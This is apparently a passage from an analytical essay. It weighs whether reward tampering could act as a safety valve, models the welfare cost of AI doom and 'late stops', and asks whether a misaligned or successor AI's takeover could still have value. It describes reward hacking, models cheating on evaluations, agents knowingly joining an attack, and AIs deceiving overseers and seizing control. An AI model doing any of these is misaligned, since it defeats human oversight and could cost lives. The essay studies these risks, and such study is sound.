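If stalled systems are harmless, preventing them might be a mistake. A writer on an online forum argues that a hackable reward is a mild safeguard. A system isn't superintelligent when training starts, and it may become able to tamper with its reward before it is. Once it can get full reward by tampering, it gains nothing from becoming more intelligent, so it never reaches the level at which it could take over. The writer concludes, with only some confidence, that research that closes the easy routes to tampering without giving the system a good goal would be worse than no research.

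Menezes reaches a similar conclusion from his theory that designed superintelligences become inert. In his account, a system that is smarter than people but can't defeat the best protection they can put around its utility function still has to pursue its original goal, so the usual dangers apply. A system intelligent enough to defeat that protection rewrites the goal and stops. Better protection takes more intelligence to defeat, so it widens the range of intelligence in which a system is dangerous.

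He also warns that a designed system might set up a population of evolving AI systems before it breaks the lock, and evolution would favour the ones that try to survive. Suppose the system has a 10% chance each month of breaking the lock and a 1% chance of starting such a population. The chance that the population comes first is then roughly 9%. If engineers make the lock ten times as hard to break, that chance rises to about 50%.

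Menezes's warning is reasonable for a system that has a wrong goal and would drop it for an easier one as soon as it could. It doesn't apply to protecting a good goal, or to a system that judges changes by its present goal and so needs no lock. A system that wireheads may also go on to defend its reward, in which case breaking the lock doesn't make it safe.

Participants in the forum discussion argue that if a system stalled harmlessly, its builders would shut it down and try another design, so the safety would last only until the next attempt. One commenter imagines a system whose goal is for current to flow through a certain wire in its own circuits. It might build a second AI to maximise that current, then burn itself out with a huge surge. The second AI would recover the burnt circuits from the rubbish and take over the world to keep them powered, so self-destruction would not even delay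 the takeover. The same commenter concedes that a spectacular enough failure might frighten people into stopping further attempts.

Another reply is that companies will block each method of reward tampering as they discover it, whatever safety researchers decide, because they want systems that do something else. A system that stalls by tampering with its reward is safe for the public partly because it does nothing useful, but that also gives its owner a reason to pay engineers to fix it.

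Current models give some reason to doubt the valve. Sol found ways to cheat more often than the other public models METR has evaluated, yet it is also one of the most capable models in *CEO-BENCH*. The small models that learned to inflate their own grades showed that training can directly reward tampering. But developers decide how much further to train a model's successors. When they find a hack, they can change the reward and carry on, so a model's lack of interest in becoming more intelligent would not hold back progress for long.

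### Faults that appear after deployment

The selection argument assumes that owners will notice a stall while they can still act on it. But some faults would pass every review because the conditions that trigger them haven't occurred yet. The Hugging Face attack arose from exercises that their designers didn't know were impossible. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

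Wireheading could be a fault of this kind. If Menezes is right, a weak lock would tend to produce an early stall, which the owners could repair. A strong lock might delay the stall for twenty years, during which the system would look like a great success and people would come to rely on it.

An owner's trust can also create the conditions for failure. Suppose the hospital company lets its system read the register during testing but not write to it. The system can raise the total only by treating patients, so it does that very well. After ten good years, the company closes its last medical school and, to save money on clerks, gives the system permission to write to the register. The system forges the total and stalls. The company now wants to replace it but has no doctors to run the hospitals in the meantime.

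## What each outcome is worth to humanity

The harm from a system stalling would depend on what it had been running. If it had run only the hospitals, people could train new doctors, but if it had also run the farms, waterworks and power stations, everyone might die. Growiec and Prettner's model lets us compare such losses because it puts extinction, poverty and rapid growth on one scale of human welfare.

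### Two routes to doom

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three steps in their tree of outcomes, namely that an AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, takes over and is misaligned. On the second route to doom, the AI takes over with good goals but is *non-corrigible*, meaning that it can't correct them later. If the probability of that is p₄, then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

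If all four probabilities are one half, the two routes have a combined probability of 12.5% + 6.25% = 18.75%. "Cornucopia", in which an AI with good and correctable goals takes over and the economy grows very fast, has a probability of 6.25%. In the remaining 75%, the AI never arrives or never takes over.

Two forecasts with the same p(doom) can describe very different futures. With p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5, the probability is 19.5% for doom, 10.5% for cornucopia and 70% for people keeping control of a very capable AI. Growiec and Prettner chose both sets of numbers as illustrations, to match the overall estimates of well-known people. They know of no expert who has estimated the four probabilities separately.

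They describe five ways for a takeover to end badly:

1. The AI doesn't care about people. It uses energy and materials for something else, such as paperclips, and people die for lack of them.
2. The AI's idea of human welfare is too narrow. It leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or oxygen, and stops providing it as soon as it has the technology to produce everything else without it.
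3. The AI's idea of human welfare is too broad. It includes something lethal, such as a new drug that causes bliss and addiction.
4. Economic growth has side effects that build up unnoticed, such as pollution, a greater danger of war, or despair among people who no longer have any say in their lives.
5. The AI stops working.

For the first four, Growiec and Prettner specify when people die or how the risk of extinction changes over time. In one version of the fourth, the yearly risk is a constant ε times the logarithm of consumption. If ε is 0.001 and consumption starts at subsistence and grows by 30% a year, humanity survives for another 72 years on average.

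For the fifth case, the late stop, the paper gives only a stopping date and a description of the aftermath, which people may or may not survive. It doesn't calculate the welfare loss for this case separately, but it includes most of the information needed to do so.

### Why the planner refuses small risks

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and has to decide whether to build the AI. The planner converts consumption into wellbeing with a standard formula:

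u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and θ measures risk aversion. When θ is 1.5, the formula becomes 2 × (1 − 1/√C). Wellbeing is 0 at subsistence, 1.8 at a hundred times subsistence and 1.98 at ten thousand times, and it never exceeds 2. People who are already rich therefore gain very little wellbeing from becoming richer, but would still lose all of it if they died.

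In the paper's main example, θ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and the AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. Suppose first that the AI is certain to cause extinction T years after it takes over. Welfare is then

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀e^(gt)) dt, from t = 0 to T

where ρ is the discount rate, g the growth rate and C₀ consumption at the start. The planner accepts this only if T is at least 196 years. If the AI causes either immediate extinction or cornucopia, the planner accepts a probability of extinction of at most about 0.0028, which is 0.28%. One passage in the paper prints this as 0.0028%, but the paper's own table and its later discussion give 0.28%.

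Both results occur because the people in the model are already very close to the ceiling of 2. Cornucopia is therefore worth only 0.28% more to them than a future without a takeover, and the planner won't risk more than that to get it. At a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens more than 196 years from now also has a weight of about 0.28%.

The planner's caution depends on how rich people are at the start, which the formula expresses as C₀, a multiple of subsistence consumption. The results in the paper's tables fit a C₀ of 47,000. That is a believable number of dollars for a year's consumption in a rich country, but as a multiple of subsistence it wrongly implies that a person can live on one dollar a year. If bare survival costs $470 a year, C₀ is 100, and the planner would accept a 6.2% risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 93 years. Even 6.2% is less than the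 10–25% chance of doom that, according to Growiec and Prettner, the heads of several AI companies have mentioned.

The acceptable date also depends on the discount rate. For a planner who discounts by only 0.2% a year, it is 3,567 years away. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that the discount rate should include the risk of human extinction. A constant 1% yearly risk from other causes would raise the rate from 3% to 4% and bring the acceptable date forward from 196 years to 147. Someone who expects humanity to die out anyway has less reason to make sacrifices to prevent it.

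### How lower risk aversion reverses the answer

With the same discounting and growth, and the paper's own starting level of consumption, the planner's answer changes completely as θ falls:

| Risk aversion θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.001% | 379 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
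| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years |

When θ is 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing has no ceiling. When θ is 0.7, wellbeing eventually grows by 9% a year, faster than the 3% discount rate. Cornucopia therefore has infinite value, and the planner would accept a 99% risk of extinction for a 1% chance of it. Hardly anyone would agree to that gamble, which is a good reason not to rely on this value of θ.

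Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals find them. They admit that people's attitudes to changes in their own consumption may not carry over to the extinction of humanity. They also worry that the few politicians and executives who will decide may be much less cautious than everyone else.

Safety still matters when risk aversion is lower. With θ at 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction rather than do without the AI. But this planner also values cornucopia enough to give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10% risk.

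Longer lives can raise the acceptable risk even when θ is high, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, studies a similar choice between growth and extinction. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, he explains that an AI that halved mortality could raise the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

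For example, a person who has a 1% chance of dying each year, and who discounts the future by 1% a year, values a life of constant quality at 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 good years. Halving the chance of death raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. The person would accept up to a 25% risk of immediate death to get that improvement.

Growiec and Prettner leave this benefit out of their main results, though they agree that a safer world would favour building the AI. The benefit would arise almost entirely in the cornucopia branch, because a misaligned system would provide the medicine only if doing so served its own goal.

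### The human cost of a late stop

If everyone dies when the AI stops, failure mode five is extinction at a fixed date, and the formula for W covers it, with T as the date the AI stops. The closest result in the paper is for an AI that starts with good goals but can't correct them, and so causes extinction after fifty years. With θ at 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 1.2% chance of this, together with a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction.

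For a stop that some people survive, the formula needs a second part:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) dt from 0 to T, plus s · n · ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₂(t)) dt from T to infinity

Here s is the probability that humanity survives the stop, n is the share of the population that survives, and C₂(t) is what the survivors consume while they rebuild. If s is zero, the stop is fatal and the second part disappears.

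No study has estimated these three numbers, but the table shows how they would affect the results. It uses the paper's main settings and a scale on which immediate extinction is 0 and the future without a takeover is 100. It assumes that after the stop, survivors start out consuming ten times the subsistence level and their consumption grows by 1.75% a year.

| Outcome | Value to humanity |
|---|---|
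| Cornucopia | 100.3 |
| Early stop | 100, minus the cost of the project |
| Late stop after 30 years, everyone survives | 90 |
| Late stop after 30 years, one person in ten survives | 63 |
| Late stop after 30 years, nobody survives | 59 |
| Immediate extinction | 0 |

The deaths matter much more than the poverty. Losing modern technology for generations takes away about 10 points, and losing nine-tenths of the population takes away another 27 if the population never recovers. The original formula would leave out those 27 points because it includes consumption per person but not the number of people.

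A fatal late stop gets as much as 59 points only because of discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the first thirty years carry more than half the weight of the future. At 0.2% a year, the same stop would get about 6 points.

The figure of 59 also depends on the AI looking after people until it stops. Whether consumption grows by 30% a year until then or stays at today's level hardly matters, because the people in the model are so close to the ceiling. But a system that starved people from the start would be worth nothing even before it stopped.

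A later stop can be worse than an earlier one, although discounting makes later stops look better. People would lose more of their skills with every year of dependence, and the old machines would rust or disappear. A stop after 10 years that left everyone alive at a thousand times subsistence would be worth 98 points, while a stop after 30 years that killed everyone would be worth 59. Training doctors and maintaining old power stations before the stop would raise s, n and C₂, but it would look like a waste of money until the stop came.

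None of these figures include the suffering during the collapse. Growiec and Prettner assume that people die if they fall below subsistence, and they give death a value of zero. So a death after a year of hunger and fighting counts as no worse than a sudden, painless one.

### Whether an AI would leave people alive

A takeover that never stops could leave people alive indefinitely. In the long run, a superintelligence would gain very little by killing them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually use. Sparing people would mainly delay its industrial expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable.

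In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses similar figures to argue that a system that cared very slightly about people might spare them. It might have picked up some concern for people in training. It might also expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping people alive. He guesses there is about a 70% chance that such a small motive exists and is strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing people.

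The argument works only for a patient system. If the system discounts the future by 3% a year, a month's delay loses about 0.25% of what it values, which is 2.5 million times a billionth. Rival AIs in an industrial race might also be unable to wait. And a very small motive to spare people would not protect them if killing them made the takeover more likely to succeed.

Overall, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

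One commenter on the notes gives no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. The commenter argues that training good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. A cruder version of concern might be satisfied by simulated people who praised the AI all day. This is a serious objection to the idea that training would leave some concern behind, but a weaker one to the idea of payment by others, which accounts for most of the commenter's 10–15%.

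*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. It reasons that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die as passive victims of industrial growth. If this is right, an average death toll of half the population is misleading, because hardly any takeover would kill about half.

The AI would also have practical reasons to keep people. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* mentions the AI's dependence on human supply chains, which would protect people only until the AI became self-sufficient. It adds that people are a useful backup because they might survive a disaster that destroys computers. That reason could last longer, but the AI wouldn't need eight billion people as a backup, and it would have no reason to give the people it kept any freedom.

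### What survival without control is worth

Growiec and Prettner assign no value to the future after doom, even though they count permanent disempowerment as doom and people could survive it. But under their own welfare formula, if an AI kept everyone at today's level of consumption for ever and never let them make another important decision, the outcome would score 99.9 out of 100. If it kept their consumption at ten times subsistence instead, the outcome would score 69.

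Most people would value a comfortable life under permanent AI control at between 0 and 99.9. The formula doesn't narrow this range, because it includes only consumption and survival. Someone who thinks self-government makes up a third of what is good about human life would lower the 99.9 to about 67.

People could also survive in much worse conditions than today's. A system with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, which Redwood Research expects would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take fewer still.

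The chance that people survive a misaligned takeover affects the planner's decision far less than lowering θ from 1.5 to 1 did. Suppose a quarter of misaligned takeovers cause extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, and in the rest people live half as well as in cornucopia. The average misaligned takeover is then worth 37.5% of cornucopia, a loss of 62.5%, so the acceptable probability of one rises from 0.28% to 0.28%/0.625, or about 0.45%. Even if the survivors lived as well as in cornucopia, it would rise only to about 1.1%.

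Deaths in takeovers that humanity survives would lower the acceptable probability again. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones, a planner who adds up everybody's wellbeing treats the death of 10% of people like a 10% chance that everyone dies. If half of all people die on average, the acceptable probability is about 0.56%, even if the survivors lose nothing else. This calculation treats the two losses as equal, although a population can recover from being halved but not from extinction.

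The planner's scale also stops at zero, so it can't represent a life that is worse than death. Greenblatt accepts that some takeovers could give people such lives, for example if the AI altered their minds against their will or used them to threaten someone else. The formula would still rank their survival at or above extinction, however badly the AI treated them.

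## What each outcome is worth impartially

Growiec and Prettner's formula assigns zero value to a future without humans, even if other beings live in it. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds, the outcome would be a catastrophe for humanity but might still have great impartial value.

Digital minds could easily outweigh humans in an impartial total. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the figure too literally. Even with only a 1% chance that software can be conscious, that figure would imply an expected ten trillion conscious digital minds for every human.

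Philosophers disagree about what makes a mind's life go well. On *hedonism*, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. On a *preference view*, it matters whether beings get what they want, and some versions don't require them to be conscious. *Total utilitarianism* adds up the wellbeing of all beings and is compatible with either account.

### A mind that only receives reward

The stalled hospital system has nothing left to do except receive its forged reward. If the system is conscious and reward feels good to it, a hedonist could count it among the happiest beings that have ever existed. If it isn't conscious, the register is just a file containing a large number, and the stall has no value in itself.

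Under some leading theories, such a system could be conscious. Global workspace theory, for example, explains consciousness by the way a brain makes information available to many of its processes at once, which a computer could also do. But even a conscious system might not enjoy its reward. Engineers use reward to change behaviour, and a signal can do that without feeling like anything. A larger total reward needn't involve more pleasure either, since the system would make the same choices if engineers multiplied every reward by a thousand.

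The system's behavior after tampering may be better evidence of what it experiences, if anything. If it has installed a constant utility function, it might do almost no further computation, and a stored number presumably has no experiences. If it receives reward at every step and watches for threats, it is still processing information, but its vigilance might feel more like anxiety than bliss.

If there is a 1% chance that the stalled system is as happy as a million people put together, its expected happiness is that of 10,000 people. If the company retrains it after a day, that adds up to about 27 years of one person's happiness, roughly half the value of saving someone with fifty good years left. An early stall therefore has little value in itself unless somebody leaves the system running.

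After a takeover, nobody could interrupt the system, and its happiness might last for millions of years, but a hedonist would still think it used its resources badly. The system that Cohen and Hutter describe uses as much energy as it can to protect a single reward signal. If the happy mind needed only a thousandth of that energy, the same energy could support up to a thousand such minds.

On a preference view, if the system's goal was a high total, then one desire has been satisfied, but the desires of the patients it stopped treating also count.

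### After self-destruction

If the hospital system erases itself early, people keep governing the future, and impartial value stays close to the baseline. The only other loss is the system's own life, and that may not be a loss, because a system that destroys itself when it expects negative reward might escape years of suffering, if negative reward feels bad.

If the system killed every human before breaking down, many creatures would remain. Bentham's Bulldog points out that almost all sentient beings are wild animals. Whether an Earth left to them would have positive value depends on whether their lives contain more pleasure than suffering.

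Another species might eventually build a civilisation. Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once, since octopuses are probably conscious and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. But as far as we know, technological civilisation has appeared on Earth only once, so we can't use history to estimate how likely it would be to appear again.

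If people never reach the stars, aliens might use them instead. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asks others who work on AI alignment whether a misaligned AI would create a world whose value rounds to zero. One researcher replies that control by a misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than Earth never producing a spacefaring civilisation, because the AI might take resources from aliens who would use them better. The researcher also thinks AI control is considerably better than nobody ever making much use of other galaxies.

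These two judgements are compatible. In another discussion, the researcher values a future run by aliens at 50–90% of one run by people, and a future after an AI takeover at 10–30%. At the midpoints, 70% and 20%, the AI's future is worse than an empty Earth if aliens would eventually use more than 20/70, or about 29%, of the resources that the AI would take. If there are no aliens within reach, the AI's future is better than an empty Earth.

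If the AI destroyed itself after a takeover, that could be an improvement or a loss, even if no people were left to benefit. It would leave more room for aliens, but it would also end any good lives the AI had created.

### Which AIs would be good successors

In one online essay, an AI counts as a *good successor* if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI. Many AIs could fall short of that standard and still create something of value.

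The essay argues that we might owe kindness to a conscious AI, as we do to an animal, and still have good reason not to let it decide what happens to the galaxy. In the long run, what the AI wants to create matters much more than how one AI feels. For example, a conscious hospital system that enjoyed every recovery it faked would deserve some concern, but it would do nothing for other minds.

People who welcome AI successors often think of them as children who will grow up to have strange but worthwhile interests. The essay argues that a large soft-drinks company is an equally accurate comparison, since it might spread through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. That pursuit could be valuable, but nothing guarantees it. The essay also raises the concern that companies will build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, so the AIs that seem most deserving may not be the most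 deserving.

The essay still argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Its main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation and then takes control of the real world. If its members resemble people in the relevant ways, the golden rule suggests that we should treat them as we would want them to treat us. Every civilisation that faced a high risk from its own AI could hand control to one it had simulated, and these civilisations would in effect exchange worlds.

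Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by accepting control without ever giving it up. The author proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and releasing it only if it would make the same offer to others. A critic points out that a perfect simulation of another civilisation takes more computing power than that civilisation has, so people could test only smaller civilisations this way. They would have to predict a larger one's behaviour from a rough model, which might be as hard as aligning an AI. The author calls the method hideously intractable and offers it only to show that good successors are possible.

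A superintelligence that takes over after its training fails is very different from such a civilisation. Nobody has tested it for generosity, and it has already shown that it will take control without being offered it. The essay recommends aligned AI even over a successor that is probably good, because people who keep control can think for longer and still hand over control later.

### The argument that alignment is neutral

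Another writer argues that for a total utilitarian, it may hardly matter whether AIs share human desires. Wanting a luxury watch is as arbitrary as wanting a paperclip, but a person can enjoy the watch, and a conscious AI might enjoy the paperclip. Alignment changes which desires are satisfied, but it doesn't obviously change how many are satisfied or how much happiness results.

This would fail if unaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious or to want conscious beings to exist. The writer doubts that either is true. The considerations that apply to the hospital system also apply to unaligned AIs, and AIs trained on human writing would probably acquire many human moral concepts even if their preferences differed from ours.

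People are not very utilitarian. They create additional conscious beings mostly to use them, as with farm animals, and many would rather preserve a wild landscape than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. Successful alignment may enrich several billion people and leave little for anyone else, whereas unaligned AIs might be far more numerous and each consume less. The writer concludes that alignment could be good or bad by utilitarian standards and is plausibly close to neutral, but still supports it because it would benefit people alive today.

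A future without people would not necessarily be worthless. An AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave none on Earth.

The researcher who answered Neyman objects that minds designed to have excellent lives could contain far more value than minds that happen to feel something while doing a job. Suppose an economy uses 99% of its computing power for production, and 1% of that part produces mild happiness worth 1 per unit. The remaining 1% goes to minds designed for happiness, worth 1,000 per unit. For every 100 units of computing power, production contributes 99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 1, and the designed minds contribute 1,000. An AI that ran the same economy without the designed minds would lose 99.9% of the value.

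Even a minority of altruists could have a large effect. Suppose 90% of people compete for status by buying expensive land on Earth or famous stars, and 10% want to create as much happiness as they can. The first group has little use for vast amounts of computing power, so the second could buy most of it cheaply.

The defender of neutrality answers that selfish pleasure counts as much as altruistic pleasure. If an AI used half its computing power to give itself wonderful experiences, that could be as good as an altruist creating another mind to have them. In the example above, it would be worth 50,000, far more than the 1,000 from the designed minds. The researcher doubts that AIs will want such experiences, because current training is more likely to make them want particular results in the world. Selfish beings would also have no reason to create many others like themselves.

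They agree that almost all the value depends on whether somebody deliberately aims at good experiences, but disagree about who is more likely to do so. Another critic of neutrality imagines a million sets of values that all fit our general moral concepts, one of which is total utilitarianism. Suppose human society contains 1,000 of these sets with equal resources, and we know that total utilitarianism is one of them, so it receives a thousandth of the resources. If AIs instead hold sets drawn at random from the million, total utilitarianism receives a millionth on average, however many they hold.

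This is a fair answer to a claim based on ignorance of what AIs would want. But it depends heavily on the AI's values being random, and a system trained on human writing would not get its values at random. On the evidence so far, people have an advantage because some of them already hold the relevant aim, but nobody can say how large that advantage is.

If people keep control of the future, they might not use it well. Bentham's Bulldog expects a future that nobody steers by a moral view to be worth less than 1% as much as the best one, because people seldom ask what would do the most good. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, because some people are sadists. Even so, Bentham's Bulldog thinks that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad.

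### What the estimates measure

Several people have put numbers on a future controlled by misaligned AI. They use different scales, and all of them describe their figures as guesses or illustrations:

| Who made the guess | Value of the AI's future | What counts as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the essay on successors | about 25%, possibly 0% or over 90% | the value lost by building an unaligned AI |
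| Researcher who answered Neyman | about 11% | control by the researcher's own considered values |
| The same researcher, elsewhere | 10–30% | human control |
| Defender of neutrality | 15% if built now, 25% if built in a century | an aligned AI built now |

The researcher's two figures are consistent. Human control is worth about two-thirds on the first scale, because other people's considered values would differ somewhat from the researcher's own. An AI's future is worth a ninth on that scale, which is about a sixth (17%) of the value of human control.

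The defender of neutrality gives almost the same number, 15%, for a very different reason. On that person's scale, even an aligned AI is worth only half as much if people wait a century to build it, because nearly everyone alive today will have died by then. The 15% therefore reflects a strong concern for existing people and is not an estimate of impartial value. The researcher's figures are much closer to such an estimate, because they concern how well an AI would use the universe's resources over the very long run.

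*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) puts misaligned takeover in the same category as human extinction, with roughly zero value. This could be consistent with the researcher's 17%, because MacAskill compares every future with the best one that people could feasibly achieve. He expects a future in which humanity avoids catastrophe to be worth less than 10% of that best future, and 17% of that is less than 1.7%, which is close to zero.

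The choice of scale affects what seems urgent. MacAskill supposes an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, followed by a future worth 10% of the best one. Removing the risk of catastrophe would then gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 100% would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. Neyman similarly puts the chance of no AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at only 20%.

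An AI that takes over is likely to have worse values than a typical AI, because it has already defeated or deceived its makers. The researcher imagines an AI whose training rewarded it for tricking its overseers and pursuing reward ruthlessly, and so has more hope for aliens than for such an AI. The defender of neutrality finds this odd, because AIs, unlike aliens, learn from human writing, and evolution also rewards deception.

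Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* applies the same reasoning to human dictators. It argues that AIs live up to human moral standards better than people do, partly because developers train them on so much good behaviour. But it compares only the AIs and people who would seize power. The paper says that an AI takeover suggests alignment has completely failed, and that the AI might have values so alien that it would do nothing worthwhile. A human who seizes power is less likely to have such alien values, but seizing power suggests bad character. An AI takeover might therefore be worse than a future shared by billions of people but better than one ruled by a single person.

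### Trade with civilisations nobody can reach

The researcher attributes perhaps half of the value of AI control to *acausal trade*. In this hypothetical kind of trade, two civilisations are too far apart to communicate, so each predicts what the other would do and acts on its prediction. Such trade could lead even an AI that cared nothing about experience to do some good. For example, a paperclip maximiser might fill some planets with happy minds because it expects a distant civilisation that values happiness to make paperclips in return.

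Another participant worries that a misaligned AI would use the same ability to manipulate vulnerable AIs in other parts of the universe, or to compete with better civilisations for influence over them. If a civilisation's effects are mostly outside the region it can reach, this harm might outweigh everything the AI did nearby.

The researcher guesses that extortion would affect no more than 5% of usable resources, while extra gains from trade might be worth about 10% of the value of our universe. No observation supports either figure. Anyone sceptical of acausal trade should leave out this half of the value and count only what the AI would do for its own reasons.

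### Suffering under AI control

Several people expect the value of AI control to be negative. One person who replied to Neyman gave this as a very uncertain best guess, based partly on ethical views that give special weight to suffering.

A superintelligence could cause enormous suffering without wanting to. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and its presence in a wide range of animals suggests it may be an efficient way to do that. A superintelligence might build something similar into the robots and smaller programs that work for it. People evolved empathy for one another, which can restrain them from such cruelty, but a single ruling AI might have no use for empathy.

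The scale of suffering depends on what a program needs in order to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that ignored this possibility could create trillions of them. If suffering requires a detailed model of oneself, fewer programs would suffer. A superintelligence might also be able to design signals that control its workers without hurting them, so the usefulness of pain in animals doesn't prove that it would use pain.

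Suppose 1% of an AI's computing power produces mild suffering which, per unit of computing power, is a thousandth as bad as the best possible experience is good. The AI could offset this suffering by devoting one part in 100,000 of its computing power to the best possible experiences. Even slight benevolence might therefore make the total positive, but with a completely indifferent AI the total would stay negative, because it would devote nothing to good experiences.

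Deliberate cruelty would be much harder to offset. The researcher guesses that the worst experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good. If so, an AI that used 1% of its resources to produce the worst experiences would have to use 5% to produce the best ones to make up for it. The researcher sees no strong reason to expect an AI to want extreme suffering for its own sake, but threats between AIs could produce it. Someone who believes happiness can never make up for severe suffering would reject all these calculations and look only at how much suffering there was.

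An AI that is nearly aligned could be worse than one with completely alien goals. The website Reducing Suffering warns that getting alignment slightly wrong might cause astronomical suffering. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has limited use for minds, and paperclips can't feel anything. But a system that had learned to keep people alive without regard for how they felt might preserve billions of them in misery.

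Even two good moral theories can imply different ideal futures. Bentham's Bulldog compares total utilitarianism with a *critical-level* theory, on which an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, and an AI can create either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 1 or 1 billion with a wellbeing of 10. Under total utilitarianism, the first world is worth 100 billion and the second 10 billion. The critical-level theory subtracts the threshold from each life's wellbeing, so the first world is worth −100 billion and the second 8 billion. An AI that had learned the wrong theory could therefore create a world that was worse than nothing while trying to do good.

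### Would a superintelligence follow moral truth?

If a superintelligence always discovered what is right and did it, a takeover would be no threat to impartial value. As Dung has argued, knowing what is right doesn't make an agent care about it. He also considers an argument by the philosopher Olle Häggström that tries to close this gap:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would be able to know them.
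3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Together, these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The first is *moral realism* and the third is a strong form of *moral internalism*. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

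Many internalists also defend the weaker claim that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Even when a moral judgement does motivate an agent, other desires can override that motivation.

Dung assumes the strong version of internalism anyway and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice but never feel any inclination to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses "ought" only to report what other people believe. Likewise, internalism allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. It implies only that the superintelligence hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

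This reply works because internalism is a claim about what to call a moral judgement, so we can't use it to predict what a machine will do. A superintelligence might make no moral judgements in the internalist's sense and still be able to state every moral truth and predict exactly what a good person would do.

The philosopher Peter Railton raises a more serious challenge. He points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely linked to learning to respond to its other features. Dung's distinction between understanding and caring leaves an evil superintelligence possible, but Railton's suggestion is about how minds normally develop. If the same training tended to produce both general ability and moral concern, evil superintelligences would be rare. The attack on Hugging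 Face gives some evidence against this, since many of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

People sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection. Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like hunger, which people don't reason themselves out of, or that AIs may differ from humans in this respect. Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to build AIs that change their values in response to good arguments, and to hand control to them after thorough testing. Such AIs might find moral truths that people would miss. But Bentham's Bulldog doesn't assume that intelligence would make them interested in morality, and relies on developers to give them that interest.

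A moral superintelligence would have little reason to destroy humanity, though it might not give us everything we wanted. Bentham's Bulldog suggests letting people keep the solar system, a tiny share of the resources, while AIs use the rest of the universe for whatever is best.

### How ethical views rank the outcomes

These differences can reverse the ranking of the outcomes. The invented scores below assume every takeover kills all people and that there are no aliens or animals to consider. The preference view in the table counts the desires of unconscious systems. The last column counts only suffering.

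| Future | Hedonism | Preference view | Human-centred view | Suffering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | 45 | 45 | 10 | −5 |
| Empty Earth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover by an unconscious AI | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover by contented AIs | 75 | 75 | 0 | −5 |
| Takeover that creates suffering workers | −30 | 10 | 0 | −50 |

In the first row, people have 10 units of happiness and digital minds have 40. Subtracting 5 units of suffering leaves a total of 45. In the last row, the workers have 20 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and the unconscious AI that directs them satisfies desires worth 40. If the system stops early, people remain in control, so that outcome belongs in the first row, with a small adjustment for anything the system felt.

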